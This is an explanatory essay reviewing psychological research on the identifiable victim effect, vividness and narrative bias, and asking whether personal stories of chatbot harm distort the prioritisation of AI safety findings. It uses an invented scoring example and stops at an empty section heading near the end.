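# Do vivid stories distort which AI safety findings get acted on first?

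## What would count as a story distorting triage?

Triage is the sorting of cases by priority when there are too many to handle at once. The word comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and the practice comes from war. Dominique-Jean Larrey, a surgeon in Napoleon's army, ruled that the dangerously wounded should be treated first, "without regard to rank or distinction". *Triage in Medicine, Part I* (Iserson and Moskop, 2007) reserves the term for situations where resources are scarce, someone assesses each case, and that person follows an established plan.

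AI companies and governments have the same kind of sorting problem. They receive safety findings, which are test results, incident reports, research results and complaints suggesting that an AI system causes or could cause harm. Triaging them means deciding which to deal with first when nobody can deal with them all at once, with or without a written plan.

The overload is easiest to document in the neighbouring field of software security. Submissions to the US national database of software vulnerabilities rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), the standards agency that runs it. Its staff analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since April 2026 they have put entries that meet set criteria first and labelled the rest "lowest priority". AI tools now produce vulnerability reports in bulk, and Valsorda (2026) argues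 in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that working out which possible flaws are real is now harder than finding them. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that companies monitoring their own AI systems have a similar burden, since people must sort and validate the automated alerts.

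Some AI safety findings concern consumer harm, meaning injury to individual users of an AI product, such as a chatbot's part in a suicide. Others concern systemic risk, meaning possible large-scale harm that has no individual victim because it would spread across society or has not happened yet. Consumer harms may be acted on sooner than they should be because they come with a story, a concrete account of one case with people and events.

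Psychologists offer three reasons why a story might distort triage. The first is the identifiable victim effect, the reported tendency to help a specific known person more than unidentified people in equal need. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) gives the example of Jessica McClure, a child stuck in a Texas well, whose family received over $700,000 for the rescue. It notes that the same money might have saved hundreds of children through preventive care. The second is the availability heuristic, which is judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Human Biases and Remedies in AI Safety and Alignment Contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) argues, without testing it, that this could lead AI developers to build their safety goals around obvious harms and underrate unprecedented ones. The third is vividness, or how concrete,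 emotionally engaging and easy to picture information is, which may be part of both other effects.

Distortion is a change in ranking caused by how a finding is presented, when the evidence and the stakes are the same. None of the above meets that definition yet.

### A benchmark for the right order

To call an order wrong, one needs some idea of the right order. A simple benchmark gives every finding a score:

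priority = probability the finding is real × yearly harm × share of that harm a fix averts ÷ cost of the fix

Most of this has precedents. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) ranks the failures of AI agents by severity × probability × exposure, a method borrowed from aerospace and medical devices. That formula leaves out how long each failure would take to fix, which matters a great deal when time is short. Iserson and Moskop quote a First World War surgical manual, which explains that an urgent case may have to wait if it would take a long time, because the surgeons could treat a dozen others, almost as urgent, in the same hours. *Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm Using Dynamic Simulation*, a modelling study of trauma care, reports that treating the worst injuries first gives poor results when resources are scarce.

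In an invented example, finding A is a chatbot harm with a named victim. Finding B is a test result suggesting that a model gives subtly unsafe advice to a very large number of unidentified people.

| | A: chatbot harm, named victim | B: abstract test result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the finding is real | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Yearly harm if real | 40 injuries | 2,000 injuries |
| Share of harm a fix averts | 0.5 | 0.2 |
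| Cost of the fix | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Yearly injuries averted per week of work | 9.5 | 12 |

B goes first. Now suppose a reviewer reads the account of A's victim and comes away believing that the problem causes 60 injuries a year, when the evidence supports 40. A's score rises to 14.25, and A moves ahead of B. This is distortion, because neither finding has changed. An overestimate of just over 26% would be enough to put A first.

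Underrating B can cause the same reversal. If a reviewer halves the probability that B is real because it is hard to picture, B's score falls to 6. In medicine, *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* defines overtriage as giving a case more urgency than it needs and undertriage as giving it less. In a queue the two errors occur together, because moving one item up pushes another down.

If the team eventually makes both fixes, choosing the wrong order leads to only about one extra expected injury. Assume that injuries fall evenly through the year and that the team works on one fix at a time. Doing A first delays B by two weeks, which adds about 4.6 expected injuries, while doing B first delays A by ten weeks, which adds about 3.7. The difference is larger when the queue never empties. If five findings like A turn up one after another and fill the ten weeks that B needed, the team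 averts 95 injuries a year when it could have averted 120, and B is still waiting. NIST has such a queue. Its backlog dates from early 2024, and the agency has given up on clearing it in full.

### When the concrete harm should go first

If we change one number in the table, so that B's fix would avert only 10% of the harm, B scores 6 and A should go first, with or without a named victim. In both versions of the example, an outsider would see a company fix the harm with a named victim and leave the abstract one for later. Acting on the concrete harm first therefore doesn't prove bias.

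There is also some reason to expect concrete harms to score well on their merits. Somebody has already been hurt, so the finding is likely to be real, and the record of the case often shows what to fix. An abstract finding may involve far more people and still rank lower because the evidence is weak or nobody knows of a fix that works.

Written rules can produce the same order without any story. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" rests mainly on harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. Lawmakers can instead write rules that favor catastrophes. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000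 users could fall below both.

Noise can also produce an odd ranking. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated the severity of ten AI incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Part of the reason is that reports are incomplete. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. To identify the model, most forms ask only for its name, but developers also need its version and the product through which the user reached it. Reviewers have to guess the rest, and their guesses are so rough that an ordinary disagreement could reverse the order of A and B. One odd ranking is therefore weak evidence of distortion. Showing distortion requires a pattern of errors that favor the findings with stories.

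### Story as evidence, story as pressure

A reviewer who ignored every story would also rank findings badly, because stories can carry real information. One well-documented case shows that a harm is possible, and its details can reveal how the harm happens, such as what the user typed, which safeguard failed, and how many messages it took. This justifies a higher probability in the formula that the finding is real. It may also make the fix easier or more effective, since engineers know where to look. Sometimes stories are the only evidence available. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, and they argue that some diffuse harms come to light only when those affected speak up.

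A single story doesn't show how much harm occurs each year. To estimate that, a reviewer needs the base rate, meaning how often something happens in the whole relevant population. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) treats recorded cases as a floor, since the true harm can't be lower than what is on record. The paper applies this approach to conversations in which a chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them. A public incident database held 12 matching entries for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Six of the 12 entries were about individual people, and they contribute almost nothing to the total.

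Incident databases that draw on news reports over-represent acute, dramatic events and under-represent slow, diffuse ones, according to Mengesha and colleagues. A reviewer who took the yearly harm directly from such a database would underrate systemic risks even without an emotional response to any story. This is a sampling problem and falls outside the definition of distortion, though it favours the same findings that vivid stories do.

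A story works as pressure when somebody uses it to move a finding up the queue without telling the reader more about how likely the harm is, how large it is or how to fix it. Some campaigners do this openly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) recommends vivid stories of present-day harm, "regardless of how common they may be", as a way to make AI a political issue. It says that the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be. This is still pressure, though it may well serve a cause that a careful ranking would also support, since the campaigners want rules that would reduce AI risks generally, including catastrophic ones.

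The same story can inform triage or distort it. The chat logs from a death are evidence to an engineer reading them for the first time, but a colleague who brings up the same death at a fifth meeting in a row is adding something closer to pressure. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for spotting triggers of cognitive bias in news articles, instead defines a personal story as harmless if it appears alongside the statistics and as a trigger if it crowds them out. That seems too lenient for triage, because a reviewer can have the figure of 40 on the page and still rank as if it were 60.

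### What a fair test holds fixed

A fair test changes how a finding is presented without changing the evidence. This is difficult because, as Small and Loewenstein point out, even a name tells readers something about the victim, and they may respond to that information. Small and Loewenstein avoided this problem by varying only whether the recipient had already been chosen, without describing the recipient.

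The equivalent test for triage would give two groups of reviewers the same queue. One group would read finding A with the victim's account. The other would read the same facts in flat report prose, with the same injury count, log details and statement of confidence. If the first group ranks A higher, the account has distorted the order.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, that comes fairly close to showing a story distorting triage. In it, 1,794 members of the public in the US, the UK and Australia each read one text about an AI risk, which either described a single victim or gave statistics on the scale of the problem. The single-victim texts raised concern slightly more, and their greater vividness accounted for nearly all of the difference. But the two versions contained different information, and the experiment measured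 concern about a risk rather than which risks people would act on first.

### What the formula leaves out

The benchmark counts only future injuries. Doctors ordinarily owe loyalty to their own patients, but *Triage in Medicine, Part II* (Moskop and Iserson, 2007) observes that triage sets this duty aside, because whoever does the sorting must assess everyone impartially. A company whose chatbot has injured someone arguably owes that person an investigation, an explanation and perhaps compensation, regardless of how the fix scores. Moskop and Iserson also discuss the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which favours whatever does most for the worst off. On that view, a few terrible injuries might outrank many mild ones.

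Choosing a unit of harm is also a problem. Some of the researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted said that severity ratings must separate harm to individuals from harm to society. *Risk of What* describes systemic harms, such as misinformation and algorithmic discrimination, as intangible and indirect harms that build up gradually. Converting these into a number of injuries requires a large judgement before any multiplication.

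The most serious gap is deep uncertainty, where nobody can put a defensible number on a risk. Mengesha and colleagues decline to give an estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. Suppose B's yearly harm could be anything from 100 to 20,000 injuries. Its score would then range from 0.6 to 120, and because A's score of 9.5 falls inside that range, the formula cannot rank the two. Reviewers will have to decide on other grounds, such as caution about catastrophes or a duty to the injured. The two-group comparison still works here, because if the victim's account alone moves A up the list, that is distortion even when nobody knows the right order.

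## Do people give more help to a named victim?

In a 1968 essay, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own", the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted the death of a particular person with a death known only as a number in a forecast. He wrote that a particular death evokes guilt, awe and a sense of responsibility, but that "most of this awesomeness disappears when we deal with statistical death". Small and Loewenstein quote this line as the origin of research on the identifiable victim effect.

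Almost thirty years later, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) tried to separate four possible causes of the effect in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*. A named person is more vivid than a number. That person's trouble is certain, while a statistical victim's is only probable. People also judge a named case after the event, when it is easier to assign blame. Finally, a named victim is a group of one, so helping that person solves the whole problem, whereas ten deaths among many millions of people seem insignificant. They found strong support only for this effect of group size.

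Small and Loewenstein doubted that group size alone explained why people give more help to an identified victim. They varied only whether the recipient had already been chosen, so that donors would not react to a victim's age or sex.

In their laboratory version, 76 students started with $10 each in tokens. Some then lost the money by drawing a card, and those who kept theirs could share it with a loser they knew only by a number. Half of the groups drew the loser's number just before deciding how much to give, and the other half drew it just after. Students gave $3.42 on average when they had already drawn the number and $2.12 when they had not. Similar shares gave nothing (15% and 19%), so the timing of the draw changed how much people gave but had little effect on whether they gave.

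The field version used a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity, that described four families. Some people read that the charity had already chosen one of the families for a new house, and others read that it would choose later. Nobody learned which family it was. The 234 readers had just earned $5 for filling in a survey. They gave $2.93 on average if the charity had already chosen and $2.33 if it had not.

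These are the best controlled of the early experiments, because donors in both groups had the same information about the people they were helping. But they are small, and the charity result only just reached p = 0.05, the usual cut-off for treating a difference as more than chance.

### Rokia

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) reported the best-known donation amounts in *Sympathy and callousness*, using much richer material. They paid people on a university campus $5 for an unrelated survey and handed them a letter from the charity Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave statistics, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi.

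Half of the 121 people in the first experiment also read a short lesson beforehand explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. In a later experiment, with 165 people, the researchers tried to change how participants were thinking without mentioning victims. Before reading the letter, some did arithmetic problems and others wrote down how words such as "baby" made them feel.

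| Before reading the letter | Average gift, Rokia | Average gift, statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson on the effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| Arithmetic | $1.19 | $1.54 |

The lesson made people consistent by reducing what they gave to Rokia, without significantly raising what they gave in response to the statistics. Having people do arithmetic had much the same effect. Participants might have taken the lesson as a hint that they ought to give Rokia less, so Small and colleagues ran another experiment in which half the lessons said that people give "more" to specific victims and half said that they give "less" to statistical ones. The wording made no detectable difference.

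Adding the statistics to Rokia's photograph also lowered gifts. In a study of 159 people, those shown only Rokia gave $2.38 on average, those shown only the statistics gave $1.14, and those shown both gave $1.43.

Small and colleagues are careful about calling this a bias. They argue only that people were inconsistent, not that they gave Rokia too much or the others too little, since there is no correct amount to give a starving child. They also suggest that the effect may do some good, because a charity that stopped using a poster child might raise less money overall.

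The gap between $2.83 and $1.17 is also hard to interpret. The two letters differed in the photograph, the name, the country and the number of people in need, and a donor could reasonably think that $5 would do more for one girl than for a famine. This experiment is a weaker test of presentation alone than the one with the numbered tokens, although its effect is far larger.

### One child or eight

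Rokia's letter identified the victim and also presented only one. In 2005 the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov tested these two features separately. They asked students in Israel what they would contribute towards an expensive drug, either for one sick child or for a group of eight. Going by the averages in The Decision Lab's *Identifying a single victim can increase willingness to donate*, people offered 93% more for one child with a name, age and picture than for eight children presented in the same way. With names and ages but no pictures, the difference was 64%. Offers for the group barely changed as the description became more detailed, so in these experiments identifying the victim raised offers only when there was a single victim.

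Other researchers later reported "compassion fade", in which sympathy and giving fall as the number of victims rises. Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026), in *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, describe an experiment in which donors gave less to Rokia and a second child, Moussa, than other donors gave to Rokia alone. Scope neglect is milder: people respond almost the same way however many victims there are. Either would matter a great deal in triage. A reviewer with severe scope neglect would treat 2,000 injuries a year as little worse than 40, whether or not any victim was named.

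Compassion fade has not held up well. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports two studies that found no difference between appeals about one person and appeals about many. In a signed 2024 peer review, the psychologist Gilad Feldman collected more such results. In one, people felt more compassion for eight children than for one, and in another, three adults attracted more help than one. Feldman complains that researchers often confuse the number of victims with whether the victims are identified, and then cite evidence for one effect as if it supported the other.

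### The case against

In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 effects from 22 experiments. The average correlation between identifying a victim and the help given was r = .05, so identification explained about a quarter of 1% of the variation in helping. The effect was reliable mainly under favourable conditions, such as when people saw a photograph of a single poor child who bore no blame. Feldman points out that the three studies best able to detect an effect found almost none, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of .004.

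Even .05 may be too high, since journals publish positive findings more readily than null ones. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies and found moderate evidence of this publication bias. After correcting for it, they estimated the effect at .002. They also calculated that the data were about 15 times as likely if the effect did not exist as if it did.

Replicability-Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that an estimate near zero from this correction method doesn't by itself show that there is no effect. The method averages over many statistical models, some of which assume that the effect is exactly zero. If those models receive most of the weight, the average ends up near zero almost regardless of what the others estimate. This is a good reason not to read .002 as a precise measurement, but it doesn't explain the study of 12,802 people, whose result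 was close to zero before any correction.

Maier and colleagues also repeated the Rokia experiment. Identifying the victim explained none of the variation in giving, with an upper limit of 0.3%, compared with about 6% in the original experiment. FORRT, an open-science group, keeps an online atlas of replications. In August 2026, its entry for the original paper, *Sympathy and callousness*, listed this replication as the only attempt and classed it as failed.

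The atlas also has just one attempt to repeat Kogut and Ritov's study, by Majumder and colleagues in 2024, and FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* classes that as failed too. Majumder and colleagues recruited 2,003 Americans online and told them about one sick child or eight who needed a $500,000 drug. People offered about the same whether or not they knew who the child was. They also offered about the same for one child as for eight, a striking case of scope neglect, since the same sum would save eight lives instead of one.

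Identification did matter in one part of that study, where people offered less when the description showed that the children were Russian. These donors were responding to what the description told them, which is the problem Small and Loewenstein had worried about.

*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, a 2024 series of experiments, may help explain why the effect seemed so plausible. Pictures and descriptions of a child reliably made people feel more emotion but mostly didn't make them more willing to donate. In one experiment, a personal letter from a child's parents did worse than a plain account of a hospital's work.

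### What defenders can say

Majumder and colleagues changed several features of the experiment they repeated. The original participants were Israeli students, who could name any sum. The new participants were online workers, who could offer at most $5. Many chose the maximum, which leaves less room for differences to appear. Majumder and colleagues also used new names and slightly distorted the pictures. Any of these changes could hide an effect, though an effect that disappears when researchers change the names and the website would be a poor basis for predictions about triage. The donations were imaginary in both experiments, so that can't explain why the results differ.

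Feldman's team ran both replications. Feldman discloses this in the review and adds that the team had started out hoping to find a solid phenomenon.

*Giving (in) to help an identified person* (Vu, Molho and colleagues, 2023) addresses several of these objections. The study was run by a separate team, used real money, and was a registered report, so a journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the team collected data. Each of the 3,671 participants chose either 60 pence for themselves and 10 pence for a child in poverty, or 50 pence each. In the first experiment, the researchers either had already picked the child or would do so afterwards, much as in Small and Loewenstein's design. In the second, some participants saw the child's name, age, nationality and photograph.

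Neither picking the child in advance nor naming the child made a difference. The generous option was chosen by 93% of participants when the researchers had already picked the child and 92% when they hadn't, and by 91% when the child was named and 93% when the child was unnamed. Vu and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, since so many participants chose the generous option that there was little room for an increase.

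Other participants in the same study could see only their own payment and had to click a button to find out what the child would get. Vu and colleagues wanted to know whether people help an identified child partly to avoid feeling guilty. If so, people should avoid the information more often when the child is named. But 52% avoided it when the child had a name and 57% when the child did not, which is not a significant difference. The share choosing generously fell to roughly 60%, low enough that a name could have raised it, but the named child still did no better (64% against 66%). The first experiment's results are less clear, with 65% for a child already picked and either 56% or 59% for one not yet picked, as both figures appear in the paper.

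The study could reliably detect an effect only if it was at least about half as large as those in the original experiments, so it could easily have missed one as small as Lee and Feeley's average.

The effect may be real but appear only under some conditions. In *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, Sabato and Kogut (2021) found that people in a bad mood gave more to identified victims, while people in a good mood showed no such preference. A 2025 paper, *Cognitive abstraction increases prosociality when loyalty is valued lowly*, reports that the effect appears in people who value loyalty highly and reverses in those who care more about impartiality. According to *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, identifying a victim can even reduce help if donors think the victim is to blame. Conditions like these could explain an average effect near zero, but researchers who test enough conditions will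 find some that seem to matter by chance, so these findings need to be replicated.

The newest evidence still doesn't support the original claim. Lee-Robbins and Adar showed 460 people a video about hunger and displacement in Somalia and let them donate up to $2 of their pay. Donations averaged $1.02 for stories of individuals, $0.86 for data and $0.75 for a mixture. The difference between stories and data could have been chance. Only the difference between stories and the mixture was statistically significant, which resembles the drop in gifts when Rokia's photograph came with statistics. *Cues Attention and Charitable Giving* (2026) found in online and field experiments that cues carrying no information can shift donations by changing what donors have in mind. That effect is closer to the availability heuristic than to sympathy for a named person.

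Opinion among people who use this research has begun to shift. In 2023, Deborah Small still said on the Social Science Bites podcast that showing donors a face tends to raise more money than giving them a statistic. UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, written for charity staff, lists the effect among the claims that failed to replicate.

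### From donations to triage

A rough calculation shows how large the effect would have to be to matter. In the earlier invented example, the chatbot harm with a named victim (A) scored 9.5 and the abstract test result (B) scored 12. Suppose a victim's story raised A's score by 61%, the same percentage by which identifying a victim raised donations. This assumption gives a sense of scale, but there is no strong reason to expect it to hold, because someone can give 61% more money without concluding that the problem is 61% bigger.

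| Evidence | Extra help for the identified victim | A's inflated score (B scores 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Small and colleagues, Rokia against statistics | 142% | 23.0 |
| Small and Loewenstein, tokens | 61% | 15.3 |
| Small and Loewenstein, housing charity | 26% | 11.9 |
| Lee and Feeley, average | about 10% | 10.4 |
| Maier and colleagues, corrected average | under 1% | 9.5 |

The two averages are converted figures. A correlation of .05 is about a tenth of a standard deviation, which in the housing experiment would be 23 cents on a gift of $2.33. An effect of that size would only reorder findings that were already nearly tied, and ordinary disagreement between reviewers probably affects the order more.

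Donors and reviewers also face different choices. A donor can keep the money, so a moving story may increase the total amount of help. A triage team has a fixed number of working hours, so time spent on one finding is taken from another. Any effect of a story therefore does more harm in triage, but the result of Small and colleagues' lesson is also less discouraging there. Donors who learned about the effect gave less to Rokia and no more to anyone else, so people in need received less money. If a reviewer lowers A's inflated rating and leaves B's unchanged, B moves ahead and gets the hours. The reviewer could still lower A's rating too far, since the lesson more than halved what Rokia received and nobody can say that $1.36 was the right amount.

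Rokia would have received the money herself, and the family in the housing experiment would have received the house. In AI triage, the named victim has usually been hurt already and may be dead. A fix protects future users instead, and nobody knows who they will be. They are statistical victims in both A and B. For a story to distort the ranking, sympathy for the person already harmed would have to carry over to these strangers, and the donation experiments don't test whether it does.

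How a team reviews reports may also affect how much it favors a named victim. In another experiment that Small and colleagues describe, Kogut and Ritov found that people gave more to a single identified victim than to a group when they saw only one of the two appeals. When they saw both and could give to either, they gave similar amounts to each. A team that compares reports side by side is more like the donors who saw both appeals, so if teams favor named victims at all, the preference should be weaker there than in a team that scores each report as it arrives.

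## Do stories outweigh statistics when people have both?

Most donors in the charity experiments saw either a person or a statistic, but not both. Someone reviewing finding A has both the victim's account and the figure of 40 injuries a year, and could give too much weight to either.

In the 1970s, psychologists began to suspect that single cases influence people more than statistics do. In 1975, Richard Nisbett and Eugene Borgida told students about an earlier experiment in which most people had been slow to help a stranger who seemed to be having a seizure, or had never helped at all. The students largely ignored this base rate when they guessed what particular participants had done. But students who heard about two unhelpful participants readily concluded that most people had behaved the same way. Kornblith (1993) recalls in *Our Native Inferential Tendencies* that Nisbett and Borgida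 saw "bleak implications for human rationality" in their results.

Two years later, they found that a few brief personal accounts of courses influenced students' choices far more than average ratings did. Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015), in *The narrative bias revisited*, call this a classic example of people failing to allow for sample size. But the students had some reason to give the accounts more weight, because an account can explain what is wrong with a course in a way that an average rating can't.

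### Vividness by itself

Nisbett later argued, with Lee Ross, that concrete cases have this power because they are vivid. Other researchers tested the idea by giving people vivid and dull versions of the same message. In 1982 Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the results and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". Blondé and Girandola (2016) quote this verdict in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* and describe later experiments that may explain why the idea persisted. People rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but those messages changed their attitudes no more than dull ones did. The belief that stories distort which AI safety findings get acted on first could rest partly on the same illusion.

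Blondé and Girandola then combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, mostly American students. Vivid messages shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. Removing a handful of outlying results cut both effects by over 40%, to 0.17 and 0.22, though Blondé and Girandola say their findings "remain also unchanged".

Even the smaller figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola left out experiments that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages, which removes some of the evidence against an effect. Their test for publication bias fell just short of significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions), which they took as a sign that bias was unlikely. Vividness also changed attitudes less for negative topics, such as a disease, than for positive ones, such as a product for sale, and safety findings are nearly always negative.

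Most of these 43 experiments tested pictures or concrete wording. Only ten compared a testimonial or case history with neutral or statistical information. Personal stories changed intentions more than other kinds of vividness did, but that comparison is based on five experiments, one of which reported an effect of 2.22 standard deviations, far larger than any of the others.

### Severe threats to other people

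A larger review, *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020), combined 61 papers on stories and statistics and found that neither was more persuasive overall. Stories persuaded people more when emotional engagement was high, as when a threat was severe, concerned health or affected the reader personally. Statistics persuaded people more when the threat was mild, did not concern health or affected someone else. *UTA study* (Booth, 2020), a university press release about the review, attributes this to people relying on anecdotes when they feel anxious and vulnerable.

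When a triage officer assesses a chatbot's part in a suicide, the threat is severe and concerns health, and both factors should favour the story. But the threat is to other people, which should favour the statistics. Nothing suggests that these three factors carry equal weight, so having two on one side doesn't settle which kind of evidence will have more influence.

Freling, Saini and Yang (2014), in *Involved but Inaccurate*, asked 293 people to choose between two car insurance policies for a long trip abroad. Customer satisfaction ratings favoured one policy, and a colleague's experience favoured the other. When the researchers made the decision matter more without making people feel vulnerable, people relied less on the colleague's experience, but when they did so by raising the chance of trouble, people relied on it more. In a second experiment, they traced this difference to emotional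 engagement.

Most triage officers are in the first position, since the decision matters a lot but they are not the ones in danger. In *How the persuasiveness of statistical evidence compared to personal testimonials depends on...*, Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus (2024) reach a similar result. In their experiments, statistics became more persuasive relative to personal testimonials as an issue became more distant from the reader, or as the reader thought about it more abstractly. They claim only this relative shift. Of two earlier tests they discuss, one found no difference in people's intentions, and the other found the shift but not the outright advantages its authors had predicted.

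Stories should therefore have less influence on a triage officer than on a patient choosing a treatment. That could change if the officer expects to answer for the next death in court or in the press. The threat is then also to the officer, who should give the story more weight if the insurance result applies here. An officer who has just read a teenager's last messages may also be more engaged than one closing the fiftieth ticket of the day.

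### A case that the numbers already include

Even if statistics are more persuasive than stories, a story can still distort a ranking if it sways a reviewer who already has the statistic. Jaramillo, Horne and Goldwater (2019) tested for this effect in *The impact of anecdotal information on medical decision-making*, using a story that added no information to the statistics.

Participants read that vitamin B-12 injections had worked for 87.3% of the 1,000 people in a trial for chronic headaches. Some also read about Jamie, a patient in the trial whose headaches had continued after an injection. Jamie had no side effects and was already counted in the 12.7% for whom the injections hadn't worked, so the story shouldn't have changed anyone's opinion of the treatment. Yet people who read it rated the injections as less effective and were less willing to give them to their children.

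In a second experiment, Jaramillo and colleagues stated that the injections had failed for 12.7% of patients, and Jamie's story still lowered the ratings. Adding a patient who had recovered didn't reliably reverse this effect. In a third experiment, with 1,539 people, showing the trial's results with icons raised opinions of the treatment but didn't eliminate the story's effect.

Jaramillo and colleagues conclude that Jamie's story caused people to ignore the trial. Their experiments can't establish this, because everyone in the first two who read about the failed treatment also saw the statistics. People may have taken the trial into account and still rated the treatment lower because of the story. Even that smaller effect would be enough to change the order of a queue of safety findings. The victim in finding A is likewise already counted among the 40 injuries, so a reviewer who knows that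 number shouldn't move the finding up after reading the victim's story, unless the story shows something new about the cause or the fix.

### How likely, or how risky?

Jamie's readers rated the treatment on a five-point scale from "Not effective at all" to "Extremely effective". The results might have differed if they had estimated a percentage instead, because Betsch and colleagues found that the influence of stories depends heavily on which question people answer.

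In one experiment, 277 German students were told that a fictional vaccine for a fictional disease caused adverse events in either 5% or 40% of people. They then read 20 posts from an online message board, of which either one (5%) or eight (40%) described an adverse event, so the posts sometimes contradicted the official figure. Some students first estimated the probability of an adverse event as a percentage. Others first rated that probability in words, from "almost zero" to "almost certain", or moved a slider to show how risky they thought the vaccine was.

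The table gives the influence of each kind of information on a standardised scale, where 0 means none.

| Question | Influence of the official figure | Influence of the posts |
|---|---|---|
| How likely? (percentage) | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| How likely? (seven worded options) | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| How risky? (slider) | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| How risky? (slider, after judging the probability) | 0.51 | 0.16 |

Stories outweighed the official figure only when people judged risk without first judging probability. Using words instead of numbers made less difference, since the posts had about the same small influence on both probability questions. About 96% of the students could still recall the official figure afterwards, so forgetting it does not explain why the stories outweighed it. Forgetting is a separate problem when time passes between reading and deciding.

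Betsch and colleagues found that the posts influenced the slider even after they allowed for how severe and how probable the students thought the adverse events were. Using the posts to judge severity could be defended, since risk includes severity and the posts described what an adverse event was like, but that doesn't fully explain their influence. The posts also raised perceived risk more easily than they lowered it.

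The slider was also the best predictor of whether students intended to get vaccinated. In a second experiment, with 464 people online, percentage estimates were unrelated to intentions. Accurate estimates may therefore not lead to accurate decisions, because people can get the probability right and still act on a general sense of danger.

The benchmark formula requires a reviewer to estimate probability and yearly harm separately, which is close to answering the percentage question. A reviewer who instead reads the file and labels the finding "high risk" is doing something closer to answering the slider question, and should be easier for a story to sway.

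The second experiment also varied the number of posts. Four alarming posts out of 10 had the same effect as eight out of 20, so people seemed to be calculating a rate from the posts and treating it as a second statistic. That could be a serious problem in triage. The message board included posts from people whose vaccinations had gone well, but an incident queue contains almost only reports of harm, because people don't report uneventful conversations with a chatbot. A reviewer who judged the rate of harm from the queue would greatly overestimate it.

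### Stories that turn out to be false

First reports of an incident are often partly wrong and are corrected later. Psychologists have long known about the continued influence effect, in which discredited information can keep shaping people's reasoning even when they remember the correction. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) tested whether a story keeps more influence after it is corrected than a bare judgement does.

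In one study, 1,500 people recruited online guessed what percentage of analysts had rated each of four imaginary companies positively. Every percentage was equally likely, so the best guess without further information was 50%.

Participants then saw one randomly chosen analyst's verdict on whether the company was good or bad. There was a 50% chance that this verdict was about a different company. For two of the companies, participants saw only the verdict. For the other two, the analyst also supported it with a paragraph, for example by praising the "exceptional caliber" of the leadership. Half the participants read this as text, and the other half watched an animated analyst deliver it on video.

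After making a first guess, participants learned whether the verdict was about the company they were guessing about. If it wasn't, what they had seen was irrelevant and the right answer was 50 again. They made a second guess, knowing that accuracy improved their chance of a $30 bonus.

When the verdict had come alone, these second guesses were still 1.3 points from 50, in the direction of the verdict. When it had come with a story, they were 4.2 points from 50. Musolff and colleagues call the difference of about 3 points the qualitative residue.

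They ran several more versions of the experiment to find out whether people had simply missed the correction.

| Version | Points from 50 after a bare verdict | Points from 50 after a story |
|---|---|---|
| Original, text | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Original, video | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Correction on the same screen as the guess | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Participants confirmed reading the correction | −0.1 | 4.3 |
| Participants knew in advance that the verdict was irrelevant | 0.5 | 3.5 |
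| Neutral story, text | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The most surprising result is in the fifth row. These participants knew before they heard the story that the analyst was describing a different company, but the story still influenced them. The extra effect of video in the original experiment could have been due to chance.

In the neutral stories, the analyst still called the company good or bad, but the rest of the paragraph gave only plain facts, such as that the firm sold software and had offices in several places. The neutral story and the bare verdict differed by 0.87 points, which was not significant. Musolff and colleagues conclude that removing the praise or criticism eliminates the residue, but their data don't quite show this. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.67 to 2.41, and 2.41 is exactly the residue that ordinary stories left in text, so the neutral stories may have left no residue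 or as much as the ordinary ones.

### Why a discredited story might linger

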